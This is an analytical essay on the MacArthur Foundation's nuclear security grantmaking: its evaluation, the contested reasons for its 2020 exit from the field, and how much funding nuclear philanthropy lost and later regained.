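The clearest successes were in national policy on nuclear materials. In a 2000 agreement with Russia, the United States promised to dispose of 34 tons of surplus plutonium. The Department of Energy planned to turn half of it into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, at a new plant in South Carolina. Grantees argued for years that making the fuel posed its own proliferation risk and that there were safer ways to dispose of the plutonium. By 2014 the expected cost of completing the plant had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion. In 2017 Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction, and the department ended the project the next year.

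Officials told the evaluators that outside experts had influenced the debate. But the plant was so far over budget that it probably had other opponents, and the campaign had begun long before MacArthur's Big Bet. The closure also left the government with the plutonium and no finished way to dispose of it. Congress later funded plans to make nuclear bomb cores at the same site, which grantees had not wanted, although those plans did not require new weapons-usable material.

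Grantees also wanted the United States Navy to stop using highly enriched uranium as submarine fuel. France already ran some naval reactors on low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to use in a weapon. Navy officials resisted, but Congress provided $5 million a year for research from 2016, raised this to $10 million in 2019 and continued it in 2020. Congressional staff confirmed that grantees had helped. One grantee called the funding "more progress than anybody could have hoped for." The money paid only for research, and converting the fleet remained a distant prospect.

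Japan was a better example of preparation. It had a large plutonium stock because it separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, but most of its reactors had been shut since the 2011 Fukushima accident and could not use it. Its 1988 nuclear agreement with the United States allowed either side to renegotiate after 30 years. One grantee noticed this in 2015 and began pressing both governments to reduce the stock. In July 2018 the Japanese government acknowledged for the first time that it needed to do so, and its Atomic Energy Commission later adopted some of the grantee's recommendations. Former American officials confirmed the grantee's influence. An expert can foresee this kind of opportunity, and the grantee's role is more believable because it began its work three years before the government's acknowledgment.

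In Finland, a grantee worked with the nuclear regulator to develop a tamper-resistant record of used fuel buried deep underground. The system used blockchain and was still a pilot.

The evaluators chose these four as some of their clearest examples, so they don't show how often grantees succeeded. A separate list of nine topics in grantees' research on materials includes plans by South Korea and China to use plutonium for power, a possible nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, and Brazil's planned nuclear submarines. The evaluators reported no policy change on any of these. But neither list is complete, and governments may never have reached a decision on some topics. Judging how well grantees used their opportunities would require a list of all the relevant decisions governments faced, including those that went against the grantees.

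International measures fared worse. Some grantees had helped to draft a treaty to ban further production of weapons-usable material, and in 2018 a group of them advised the United Nations body preparing for negotiations, but the effort stalled. Countries without nuclear weapons saw the treaty as a step towards disarmament, which made some nuclear-armed countries wary of it. Latin American governments also did not agree to a regional ban on highly enriched uranium. The grantees said they could not overcome these obstacles.

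### Keeping talks open

Much of the work on the regime consisted of unofficial meetings. In *track 2* talks, experts and former officials meet without representing their governments, and in *track 1.5* talks, serving officials take part informally. MacArthur funded both kinds of talks on Iran and North Korea, and track 2 talks between Americans and Russians.

Participants praised these meetings, but participants usually do, so how governments used the meetings is better evidence of their worth. The American government sometimes supplied unofficial questions and messages for the other side, and a representative of U.S. Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, requested one of the exchanges with Russians. These actions suggest that officials saw some value in the talks.

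However, the evaluators found that the meetings had not made official talks more productive. North Korea was the clearest disappointment. Grantees had supported dialogue before the 2018 Singapore summit, but official talks between the American and North Korean leaders then stalled, and grantees had no obvious way to influence either man.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, known as the JCPOA, limited the country's nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. After the United States withdrew in 2018, MacArthur's grantees aimed to delay the agreement's collapse, mainly by keeping European governments committed to it. One grantee said that "a slow death of the JCPOA is better than a quick death." That may well be right, since a slower collapse leaves time for a new president to revive the agreement. But showing that the grants delayed the collapse would require knowing how long European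 governments would have supported the agreement without them.

### The regime and the world's stocks

The theory of change had four measures of a stable regime.

| Measure | Position by mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| No new countries with nuclear weapons | Held |
| No significant increase in the number of weapons | Held, although the United States and Russia were improving the quality of theirs |
| Little or no erosion of treaties and norms | Worsened |
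| Policymakers speak and act as if the regime is stable | Worsened |

The United States had left the Iran agreement and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Russian missiles. It had also decided to leave the Treaty on Open Skies, which permits observation flights over other members' territory. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, was close to expiring, and its renewal was in doubt. Gienapp and colleagues concluded that the regime was "considerably weaker" than when the program began.

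The evaluators could not connect the grants to the two measures that had held up, because the program did little that would directly affect how many weapons a country has. Similar caution applies to connecting the grants to the treaty withdrawals, since the White House decided to leave the treaties. Those decisions count more heavily against the theory of change than against the grants, because the staff had predicted that such work would help produce a stable regime.

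The world's stocks of weapons-usable material had barely changed. The evaluators reported about 1,370 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in 2015 and 1,315 in 2019, a fall of 4 percent. Separated plutonium rose from about 505 to 520 tonnes, or 3 percent. The uranium estimates have margins of error of 125 tonnes either way in 2015 and 130 in 2019, more than twice the size of the fall. The plutonium ranges for the two years also overlap.

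The fall in uranium is probably still real. Almost all the uncertainty concerns Russia's stock, and an error in the estimate of what Russia had already produced would affect both years in the same way. The United States and Russia were also disposing of uranium their militaries no longer needed. The evaluators found no link between the reduction and the grants. Even if the grantees had caused the whole reduction, eliminating the remaining uranium at the same pace would take about 95 years.

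The evaluators called the evidence on the regime mixed. They saw no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 unless both outside conditions and the program changed, and no clear path to an agreement by 2030. The Big Bet's main goal depended on such a treaty, but the evaluators noted that an agreement had "not been a primary focus of grant investments" and that only a few grantees were working towards one.

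### Why the later steps looked unlikely

The evaluators considered several reasons for the lack of progress after the early steps. The political environment was hostile. Their data might have been too weak to detect the grants' effects. The theory of change might have had logical gaps, and parts of it, such as the search for alternatives to nuclear deterrence, were unfinished.

These explanations have different implications for the nuclear field. If politics was to blame, the grantees might succeed under another government. If the data were too weak, the grantees might already have done more good than anyone could see. If the theory had a gap, that was MacArthur's mistake, and better grantees would not necessarily have fixed it.

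The evaluators did not determine how much each explanation mattered. They concentrated on the theory because they wanted to help MacArthur improve its strategy, which made sense because the foundation had control over its plans but not over who was president. But this focus could easily lead readers to infer that the theory's flaws were the main cause of the failure, which the evaluators never showed.

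The evaluators' strongest evidence favors the political explanation. Grantees had been effective when governments were already considering a decision, but they could not consistently create such openings or keep them from closing. The evaluators therefore wrote that slow progress might reflect a lack of openings more than a lack of ability. However, most of their examples come from the fuel cycle, where decisions were often technical and made within one country. Persuading Congress to fund research on submarine fuel does not show that the field could secure a treaty between hostile governments if the chance came.

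The theory also had gaps. It relied on an "inside game" of informing officials, usually below the top level, even though presidents and ministers make the important nuclear decisions. The staff had left out public campaigns because they expected such campaigns to be expensive and uncertain. The theory did not define how stable the regime had to be before negotiations could succeed, so nobody could have said with confidence in 2025 whether the program had reached its first milestone.

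The program also probably never tested its theory properly. Multiple grantees told the evaluators that they had known little about MacArthur's strategy, or even its goal, when they received their grants. The foundation explained the theory to them at meetings in September and October 2019, near the end of the period under review. If the theory depended on grantees working towards shared outcomes, many had been working without those outcomes in mind, so its failure is weak evidence about what a coordinated field might achieve.

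The field was also poorly coordinated. Grantees pursued many goals and sometimes duplicated one another's work. Some feared that collaboration would cost them funding because there were so few donors. Grantees had a reason to keep several approaches going, since nobody knew which opportunity would come next, but the evaluators doubted that loosely connected work could stabilize the regime. Most of the informants had reason to be flattering, so their admissions about poor coordination are more credible than their accounts of their own influence.

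More interviews would not have solved the problem of *contribution*, which means working out how much of a result the grants caused. The evaluators wrote that it was hard to isolate the effect of any particular set of investments when grantees and outside events kept affecting one another. Some of the work predated the program, and grantees often had other funders. A stronger study might have compared policy areas with and without MacArthur grants, or asked officials to recall a decision before telling them which organization had paid for the advice. Even then, it would have been hard to assess the palliative work, because nobody can observe how quickly the regime would have weakened without it.

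Ruedy had warned in Democracy Fund's *When the Evidence Isn't Evident* (2019) that slow, protective work is the least likely to show measurable results within a set period, because it is easier to explain why something changed than why it stayed the same. Funders who insist on clear evidence will tend to abandon such work even when it is valuable. She also warned of the opposite error, in which funders continue only because they are reluctant to give up on money already spent, and call this patience. MacArthur's evaluators could not rule out either error from the data they had.

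### What the evaluation can support

The MacArthur Foundation published the findings with a note that applying them to the wider nuclear field, or to grantees' efforts in general, would be a "misuse of this report." The note is correct about the main finding, because a forecast that one plan would miss its deadlines cannot show that 88 organizations had stalled, let alone the groups that MacArthur did not fund.

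But some of the evaluation's findings bear on the field, and the note goes too far if it means otherwise. The officials who complained about poor timing were describing how nuclear experts work with Congress. Groups seeking money from the same few donors are likely to compete whatever MacArthur's goals are. The evaluators also observed that the dominance of white men among nuclear experts made it harder to attract other people and broaden the field's ideas. These findings come from a limited sample, but it would be odd to ignore them just because the foundation commissioned the work for a different purpose.

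MacArthur also drew broad conclusions when the findings were favorable. Chang and colleagues wrote in January 2021 that grantees were having "a deep and critical impact on the nuclear field." The foundation's later summary of the program said the evaluation found that they had "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons." Gienapp's team had been more careful, describing contributions to particular policies and a palliative effect on the regime without estimating how much nuclear risk had fallen. Chang and colleagues also overstated the political obstacles when they wrote that the Trump administration's actions had "made it impossible to reduce nuclear risk in recent years." The South Carolina plant closed under that administration, and the evaluators counted its closure among the grantees' successes.

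Gienapp and colleagues recommended that MacArthur define a stable regime, explain how a stronger field would lead to the later outcomes, and decide which parts of the program were indispensable. They suggested closer coordination among grantees and some public campaigning, perhaps in districts with nuclear facilities, where voters might influence a particular legislator. They also identified opportunities that did not depend on good relations between Washington and Moscow. New types of civilian reactor were coming, some of which might use plutonium, and there were no adequate rules for them. Japan still had to act on its promise to reduce its plutonium stock. Outside groups also had a formal role at conferences on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the central agreement of the regime, and could speak directly to governments there.

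The evaluators advised MacArthur to revise the theory of change before making significant new grants, and they referred to "the next period of work." They did not recommend ending the program, but the foundation decided to leave the field.

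## The reasons given for leaving, and the dispute over them

Almost everyone who has publicly explained MacArthur's decision either worked for the foundation or took money from it. The staff knew what had happened in the meetings, but they were writing for their employer's website and had good reason to describe an orderly decision. Grantees had to work out the reasons from outside, and blaming a new president was more comfortable for them than blaming their own results. Some also had a reason to be polite. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding* quotes John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, as saying that his group was "keeping our channels open" in the hope that MacArthur would reconsider.

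These statements are still useful, because anyone can check the dates and job changes they mention, and because an admission that embarrasses the speaker deserves more weight than a compliment.

### The argument from the deadline

MacArthur's official explanation comes mainly from Valerie Chang, the managing director who headed the nuclear team after the decision, and from Kalionzes and Schlater. Chang gave Inside Philanthropy a compact version, which comes to three premises and a conclusion:

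1. A Big Bet has a time limit.
2. At its midpoint review, it has to show a path to its goal within that limit.
3. The review of Nuclear Challenges found no such path.
4. MacArthur should therefore end the Nuclear Challenges Big Bet.

The first premise is solid, since the time limit was part of the design from 2015. The second is less certain because, although MacArthur did review its Big Bets, a bad review can lead to a new plan instead of closure. When political conditions became unfavorable to the nuclear program in 2017, the board kept the program and moved money within it.

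The third premise leaves out a condition. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, saw no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 "unless the landscape evolves" and MacArthur changed its theory and its grants. The foundation controlled its theory and grants, and the landscape looked more hopeful within two months of the report, when Joe Biden won the presidential election.

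In their new year message of January 2021, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater welcomed Biden's victory but thought it was "likely not enough to make substantial strides" in the time the Big Bet had left. This was MacArthur's own judgment, not that of the evaluators, who had stopped collecting data the previous June. It fits awkwardly with the staff's earlier timetable, whose 2025 date depended on having a supportive president for a full term, which they now expected to have. But Biden would have had to spend part of that term repairing the damage from Trump's withdrawals, so the pessimism seems a reasonable forecast, though the foundation published little reasoning for it.

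The critics mostly accepted the forecast. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that experts and policymakers had been trying to end the production of weapons-usable material since the 1960s, and that the prospects of near-term progress were "not high." This significant concession from a grantee supports the decision to end this bet. But MacArthur had chosen the goal, and if a well-informed grantee would have expected the bet to miss its deadline, missing it is only weak evidence about how good the grantees were.

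Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst at the Stimson Center, made the same complaint more sharply. MacArthur funded the center and had helped to pay for his book on the history of arms control. His *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* argued that MacArthur had bet on stopping the production of material for weapons and then left because the problem persisted. He preferred to count every year without a nuclear war as a success. That standard has the opposite defect, because a program could meet it every year without having done anything. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, including during the decades before MacArthur made its first nuclear grant.

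### From one strategy to every nuclear grant

The argument so far, if it is right, justifies ending only one strategy, but MacArthur also stopped all its other nuclear grants. Looking back on 2021, Chang and colleagues announced in a single sentence that they had decided to close the Big Bet "and to end our nuclear grantmaking in 2023." They then gave the missing line of sight as the reason. The MacArthur Foundation's *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field* separates the two steps more clearly. The foundation would first shift away from the program's strategy, then leave the nuclear field once the capstone was over. The absence of a path to the Big Bet's goals is a reason for the shift, but at least one more premise is needed to justify leaving the field.

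The evaluation gives little support to one possible reason for leaving, that no other nuclear goal was within reach. Gienapp and colleagues listed openings that did not require a global treaty, such as disposing of uranium and plutonium that the American and Russian militaries had already declared surplus. In the passage most favorable to MacArthur, they doubted that the current mix of grants could prevent further damage to the regime by 2025 "or on any other timeline." If they were right, a longer deadline would not have been enough. But their doubt was about the current mix, which they recommended changing.

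Another possible reason is that MacArthur had no other program that could make nuclear grants, which was roughly true in 2020. When the foundation cut back its programs under Stasch, it planned to wind down the older peace and security program except for the nuclear work, as Inside Philanthropy reported at the launch. That work became the Big Bet, so closing the bet left MacArthur without a nuclear program.

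In his 2022 essay, Palfrey described two kinds of MacArthur program that had no time limit: *Enduring Commitments*, for areas central to the foundation's identity, and *Field Support*, for broad fields that its philanthropy depends on. Nuclear security had been part of MacArthur's work since 1984 and could plausibly have fit either, though perhaps not at its old size. The program had been spending about $20 million a year, while the whole Field Support category received $15.5 million in 2022, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *2022 Financial Overview*.

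The capstone shows that MacArthur could fund the field without aiming for a treaty. Chang and colleagues wrote that this last phase put less emphasis on "discrete policy outcomes" and more on new people and ideas. The foundation worked that way for three years as it left the field, but that does not prove it would have been willing to continue.

The most defensible missing premise is that the money would do more good elsewhere. This may well be true, and a foundation has no duty to stay in a field just because its grants there do some good. But supporting the premise requires comparing nuclear grants with whatever would replace them. The evaluators had examined only the nuclear grants, and neither Chang nor Palfrey offered a comparison when they explained the exit.

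### Rohlfing's account

Joan Rohlfing is president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organization that received large grants from MacArthur. When someone publicly asked her why the foundation had left, she said she could not speak for it, but offered an explanation that had little to do with lines of sight.

By Rohlfing's account, a new president had reviewed MacArthur's grants to realign the foundation's priorities. The public had been losing interest in nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War, and MacArthur's leaders and board had also come to know less about the subject. Around the same time, the foundation's lead nuclear program officer happened to leave for a job at another foundation. Rohlfing believed that by mid-2020 nobody was left at MacArthur to champion the nuclear work, and that the president and board preferred to spend the money on climate and social justice.

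She did not dispute the evaluators' forecast about the Big Bet. She objected that MacArthur could have replaced the Big Bet with another strategy, or with a bet that had better odds, and that it never explained why it ended nuclear funding altogether. The Arms Control Association had called the same choice puzzling in 2021, when the association was still due to receive capstone money. Its criticism is a little more credible because a grantee awaiting money has some reason to keep quiet.

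The dates in Rohlfing's account are correct. Palfrey succeeded Stasch in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had spent nearly a decade leading MacArthur's nuclear work, joined the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear funder, in 2020. MacArthur made its decision at the end of that year.

Rohlfing's description of the review is incomplete and may be wrong. MacArthur hired its evaluators in November 2017, while Stasch was still president, and every Big Bet was due for a midpoint review, so the nuclear program would have faced one under any president. Palfrey's arrival could have affected what the foundation did with the results. That claim is narrower than Rohlfing's, but still important.

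The program probably also had some defenders. Kalionzes and Schlater remained as senior program officers, and they and Chang described breaking the news to colleagues as "extraordinarily difficult." They may have argued for the program in private. But Belcher had been its director, while Chang oversaw MacArthur's programs more generally, so the program had probably lost its most senior specialist advocate just before the review. A comment under Krepon's article hints at what different leadership might have thought. Mitchel Wallerstein, who had spent five years as MacArthur's vice president for international grants, wrote that he was shocked by the news and agreed that the decision was shortsighted. He had evidently heard about it from outside, so he could not add anything about how the foundation had made it.

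The turn to climate and social justice is harder to confirm. Both climate and criminal justice were Big Bets before Palfrey arrived, and he later announced end dates for both. An early version of the MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* features grants to combat structural racism and inequality, which fits Rohlfing's account. But a later version records that the first new program to come out of that process was Local News, in 2024. Krepon believed that the new leadership was leaving nuclear security to make a big bet on ending homelessness. He and Rohlfing agreed that the foundation's interests had moved, but they were guessing from its announcements and named different destinations.

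An opinion article in The Hill offered another guess, that MacArthur might have lost faith in cautious, step-by-step arms control. The article listed seven other foundations that had "evidently" reached the same conclusion, including the Skoll Foundation. Yet a Skoll vice president later told Inside Philanthropy that the foundation was funding nuclear work and had no plans to change that. Foundations leave a field for many reasons, so an outsider who assumes that each departure is a judgment on arms control will often be wrong. In MacArthur's case there is a little evidence for the guess, since part of the capstone paid researchers to challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence. But the capstone also supported long-established organizations and their dialogues.

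Rohlfing's most credible remarks were criticisms of her own field, which were awkward for one of its leaders to make. She said that nuclear experts had done a poor job of explaining to the public and to funders why their work mattered, and that MacArthur's departure should be a wake-up call. This complicates her account of the decision, because if MacArthur's board no longer understood nuclear issues, the groups it funded were partly responsible. But her criticism was about how the field explained its work, and the research itself could still have been good.

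### Making room for new work

Palfrey answered critics by saying that a foundation has to end programs to start others. In 2022 he presented the nuclear exit as one of four planned closures. The amounts below are the grants Inside Philanthropy reported after the nuclear program closed to new funding.

| Big Bet | End date announced | Grants reported | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Challenges | 2023 | $130.2 million | 94 |
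| On Nigeria | 2024 | $139.5 million | 124 |
| Criminal Justice | 2025 | $323.1 million | 127 |
| Climate Solutions | 2026 | $458.7 million | 138 |

The nuclear grants, including the capstone, made up about 12 percent of the total, so ending them would not have freed much money for anything on the scale of the climate program. If the aim was to make room for new programs, closing the other three mattered far more, and MacArthur did use the room. Besides Local News, it has started a Big Bet called AI Opportunity, according to its *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

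Stasch had designed all four programs to be temporary, so they would probably have ended eventually whether or not the board cared about nuclear weapons. The closures therefore do little to help decide between Rohlfing's explanation and Palfrey's, even though a board that had simply lost interest in nuclear weapons would have had no obvious reason to end its work on prisons and climate change too. They do show that MacArthur did not end its nuclear program while leaving the other Big Bets open indefinitely.

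In late 2020, MacArthur decided to end its nuclear grants. By Inside Philanthropy's account, it publicly announced the wind-down of the Big Bets in September 2022. Between those dates, Chang had told Inside Philanthropy that all of them would end on "varying" timeframes, so the idea of ending them all predated the announcement. But the public record does not show that the foundation had set end dates for the other three Big Bets when it chose to leave the nuclear field. If it had not, the nuclear decision came first and needed a reason of its own.

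A footnote in the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) also supports this reading, because it records that the nuclear program ended earlier than originally planned. By 2022 Palfrey could accurately call 2023 a planned endpoint, but MacArthur had made that plan after the review. The review's forecast, a loss of interest in the subject, or both could explain the early end.

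According to *Planting Seeds of Accountability* (Shettima and Sines, 2025), the Nigerian program began as a campaign against corruption and was closing after ten years and 340 grants. Nuclear Challenges, by comparison, had five years of ordinary grants and then a three-year exit. If it had run for ten years from its approval in December 2015, it would have lasted until the end of 2025, the year of its first milestone.

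MacArthur also stayed in Nigeria. In March 2026, it announced a new program for young Nigerians, according to Trust Radio's *MacArthur Foundation unveils ‘Nigeria Next’ initiative* (2026). Staff from three existing programs had begun discussing the idea in 2022, and the foundation's employees in Abuja created the new program and lead it, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nigeria Next*. The consultancy that evaluated the old program presented its final report to MacArthur's board in December 2025. Itad's *Facilitating real time strategic learning and adaptation for collective action* states that the report directly informed the new program's design.

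This is close to what Rohlfing and the Arms Control Association had wanted for the nuclear field. The foundation ended a Big Bet for good, then used what it had learned to pursue a different goal in the same area. The comparison also fits Rohlfing's point about champions, since the Nigeria program still had staff inside the foundation who could design a successor, while the nuclear program had lost its director. This is only one comparison, and an office in Abuja gives a foundation other reasons to stay. Still, the Nigerian case makes it hard to argue that ending a Big Bet required MacArthur to leave the field.

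Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy he was confident that MacArthur would remain in peace and security in some form, and the foundation has since announced a Global Peace Program. National Record's *MacArthur Foundation Launches Global Peace Program to Rebuild Conflict Prevention Ecosystem* reported that the program would invest in people, institutions, ideas, knowledge and networks, which is almost a definition of field-building. The MacArthur Foundation's *Reimagining Peace* describes shifts in global power and governments' retreat from foreign commitments as real risks that also create "a rare opening."

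In January 2021, the nuclear staff treated bad politics as the main obstacle to their goals. The foundation now treats a worsening situation as a reason to begin. The likeliest explanation is that the goals are different. A program can strengthen a group of organizations without waiting for hostile governments to sign a treaty. The foundation could have chosen to do this in 2020 too, and the evaluation's findings did not rule it out.

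The missing line of sight therefore explains the end of the Big Bet fairly well but the wider exit poorly. Palfrey's wish for turnover probably explains more of the exit, and losing Belcher may have made it easier for the foundation to begin that turnover with nuclear weapons. The point about Belcher is an inference from dates and one comparison with Nigeria.

### Records that could settle the dispute

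The most useful documents would be the papers staff gave the board in late 2020 and the minutes of the discussion. If the staff had proposed a revised strategy or a smaller permanent program and the board chose to leave, Rohlfing's account would look much stronger. If they had compared nuclear grants with other uses of the money and recommended leaving, MacArthur would have had a better argument than the one it published.

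The board's approval papers from 2015 should show when the Big Bet was originally due to end and what the foundation planned to do if it failed its review. The equivalent papers for Nigeria, criminal justice and climate would show when the foundation set end dates for those programs. Setting them before December 2020 would support Palfrey's account of a general plan, while setting them later would suggest that the nuclear exit was a separate decision that the foundation later presented as part of a pattern.

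Early drafts of the capstone would help as well. Kalionzes and Schlater wrote in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* that MacArthur decided to end its nuclear grants only after it had devised a plan to spend the last $30 million. The evaluators delivered their report in September 2020, which leaves about three months for that planning if it began with the report. A draft from the spring or early summer would mean the foundation was preparing to leave before it had the full evaluation. Even that would not be conclusive, because the staff had already seen some early findings.

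Documents may leave out what people preferred not to write down, so interviews would still be necessary. Belcher could describe how much the foundation's leaders supported the program before she left. Stasch could say whether she had expected nuclear grants to continue in some form after the Big Bet. Interviewers would do best to show board members the minutes only after asking what alternatives they remember considering, because the official explanation has been public since 2021 and may have replaced their own memory of the meeting.

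## Funding figures before and after the exit

Published estimates of how much funding the field lost when MacArthur left vary widely. Some people in the field say the exit halved nuclear philanthropy, while the lowest estimate is a loss of $5 million a year, about a tenth of the total. Most of these estimates draw on the same database, and they differ mainly in the years and donors they include.

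### The index behind the estimates

The Peace and Security Funding Index is a database of grants compiled by Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations, and the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors. Gienapp and colleagues used it to compare MacArthur with other nuclear funders. They warned that the index might be incomplete because funders report their own grants, and that it leaves out anonymous donors. When they wrote in 2020, the most recent comprehensive data was from 2018.

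The evaluators had full records of MacArthur's grants, taken from the foundation's internal records, but only partial records for other funders. This makes MacArthur's share look too large, though nobody can say by how much without knowing what the anonymous donors gave.

By this comparison, MacArthur had been one of the three largest nuclear funders since 2012 and became the largest in 2016. The evaluators also cite a MacArthur analysis that found at least 17 funders giving $1 million or more a year between 2015 and 2018. Most of the other donors were much smaller than MacArthur.

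The yearly totals in the index swing a great deal. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question from about 2022, lists them:

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The total fell by about $50 million between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur had told anyone it was leaving. That is nearly three times what MacArthur gave in an average year, so MacArthur alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Some of the fall may only reflect how grants are reported, since a foundation may report all of a three-year grant in the first year, and funders can be slow to report recent grants. The 2021 total is especially doubtful because the question's author copied it so soon afterwards. Any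 estimate that uses a single year as its baseline is therefore unreliable.

### MacArthur's share of the total

The $100.8 million in grants that the evaluators counted covered 69 months, or 5.75 years, so MacArthur gave about $17.5 million a year.

The usual figure for the whole field comes from Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, who put private funding at about $47 million a year. Alexandra Toma had worked at the Peace and Security Funders Group and used its data, but wrote in a personal capacity. The sum is then:

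$17.5 million / $47 million ≈ 37 percent

$47 million − $17.5 million = $29.5 million

Toma gave a lower figure for MacArthur, about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32 percent of the total. The two figures probably describe much the same grants. Seven years at $15 million comes to $105 million, close to the evaluators' total, so the difference seems to come mainly from dividing by seven calendar years rather than 69 months.

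*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023), a guide for donors published by the charitable adviser Founders Pledge, also used $15 million and $47 million and reported a 32 percent cut. The summary in the online copy gives the total after the exit as about $30 million a year, which fits either calculation, since taking $15 million from $47 million leaves $32 million. Ruhl's figures do not independently confirm Toma's, because Ruhl was summarizing Toma's analysis, which a Founders Pledge fund had helped to pay for.

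The $47 million figure is also uncertain because Toma does not state which years it covers. If it is an average for 2014 to 2020, like the figure for MacArthur, it is hard to reconcile with the yearly totals above. Those average $57 million for 2016 to 2020, so 2014 and 2015 would have to average only about $22 million. That is possible, but funders may also have added or corrected entries between searches of the database.

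| MacArthur's grants per year | Field's total per year | MacArthur's share | Left without MacArthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million (Toma) | $47 million (Toma) | 32% | $32 million |
| $17.5 million (evaluation) | $47 million (Toma) | 37% | $29.5 million |
| $17.5 million (evaluation) | $57 million (index, average for 2016–2020) | 31% | $39.5 million |
| $15 million (Toma) | $33.5 million (index, 2020 only) | 45% | $18.5 million |

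The claim that funding halved seems to rest on a different estimate. Rohlfing said MacArthur estimated that it supplied around 45 percent of philanthropic money for nongovernmental nuclear groups, principally in the United States. Rounding 45 percent up to half exaggerates only slightly, but the focus on the United States may matter more. Most of MacArthur's nuclear grants went to American organizations, so leaving out foreign groups would shrink the field's total more than MacArthur's contribution.

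Dividing MacArthur's average annual funding by the field's total for 2020 also gives 45 percent, as the last row of the table shows. It is unclear whether MacArthur used this method, which would be a poor one because the field's total was unusually low in 2020 and the foundation's own grants that year may have been far from average.

The better supported estimate is a cut of about a third, or slightly more, which is still a large loss for a field this small. By Toma's figures, the American government was spending $63.4 billion a year on nuclear weapons, more than 1,300 times what all private donors spent on reducing the risk from them.

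### The $5 million gap and the collapse of FTX

Toma also made the most hopeful estimate of what would happen next. MacArthur would keep giving about $10 million a year through the capstone until 2023. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had launched a nuclear program and, by Toma's account, expected to give around $10 million a year. Together they would more than cover MacArthur's usual $15 million while the capstone lasted. After 2023, only Longview's $10 million would remain to replace MacArthur's $15 million, reducing the field's total from $47 million to $42 million.

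This assumed that the other funders would carry on as before, which Toma listed as an uncertainty. It also treated Longview's plans as firmer than they were. The announcement, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, described grants "potentially totalling up to $10 million initially," which could equally mean a starting budget or an annual one. When Longview published it, the program had committed one grant, of $1.6 million, to the Council on Strategic Risks.

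Much of this money was supposed to come from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had planned about $10 million a year for nuclear work. Toma does not name the fund and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, only as a donor who understood political power, but other records connect the fund to Longview. According to EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*, Longview had received $15 million from the Future Fund by July 2022. Ruhl found archived pages from the fund's website showing that one of its largest grants was partly for nuclear grantmaking. Neither source specifies how much was for nuclear work.

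Toma's estimate therefore almost certainly included the Future Fund's money under Longview's name. The two $10 million sums appear to be the same money, so anyone who counted both would have concluded that the field was about to gain $5 million a year.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to Ruhl, entities linked to it had reportedly not paid some promised grants, and a bankruptcy court might reclaim others. In December, Longview updated its announcement to say that the program's size was "now to be determined as we seek new funders." Without Longview's $10 million, Toma's $5 million gap becomes $15 million.

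Longview still had some funding. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* records an April 2022 grant of $500,000 over two years to support the grantmaking of Carl Robichaud, who had moved to Longview after running Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grants. The grant came to only $250,000 a year, and in 2023 Longview's nuclear program had only about $500,000 to give away.

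Even when the gap appeared to be only $5 million, Toma had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's withdrawal would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain." That seems a large effect for an 11 percent cut, but Toma argued that the totals were misleading because MacArthur had given large, flexible, multi-year grants, which small, restricted ones could not replace. This is plausible, since a researcher is more likely to stay in a field for a three-year job than for a six-month contract. But Toma was also trying to persuade new donors to enter the field, and the forecast relied more on professional judgment than on any count of people leaving.

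### New money since 2023

The clearest new commitment since then came in April 2025. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported on a group of funders led by Carnegie Corporation of New York, long one of the field's largest donors. Carnegie's partners were Longview and PAX sapiens, which runs the Open Nuclear Network program.

If the consortium spent its $10.2 million in one year, that would replace about two thirds of the $15 million a year that MacArthur had been giving. Spread over three years, it would replace less than a quarter. Any money that members would have given to nuclear work anyway doesn't count as replacement, and Carnegie Corporation of New York may well have given its share anyway. Carnegie counts more than 600 nuclear grants since 1983, worth over $160 million before adjusting for inflation. That averages just under $4 million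 a year, although its recent giving may be well above that.

Longview Philanthropy has also found new money. Its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that a first round of grants drew nearly 500 applications. Longview judged more than $68 million worth of proposals promising and awarded $5.4 million, about 8 percent of that sum. The $5.4 million may be part of the consortium's $10.2 million, so adding the two could double-count it.

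The $68 million is more than double Founders Pledge's estimate of the field's total yearly funding after the exit, so many people evidently wanted to do this work. But it doesn't measure the gap MacArthur left, because some applicants may never have had a MacArthur grant and others may have sent the same proposal to several funders. Longview was also raising money for the fund when it published the figure, which gave it a reason to emphasize how many good proposals it had to turn down.

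Ploughshares, the smaller funder that Belcher joined, was still operating and raising money in late 2026, as its year-end appeal, *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), shows. The appeal alone does not show whether Ploughshares now gives more than it did before MacArthur left.

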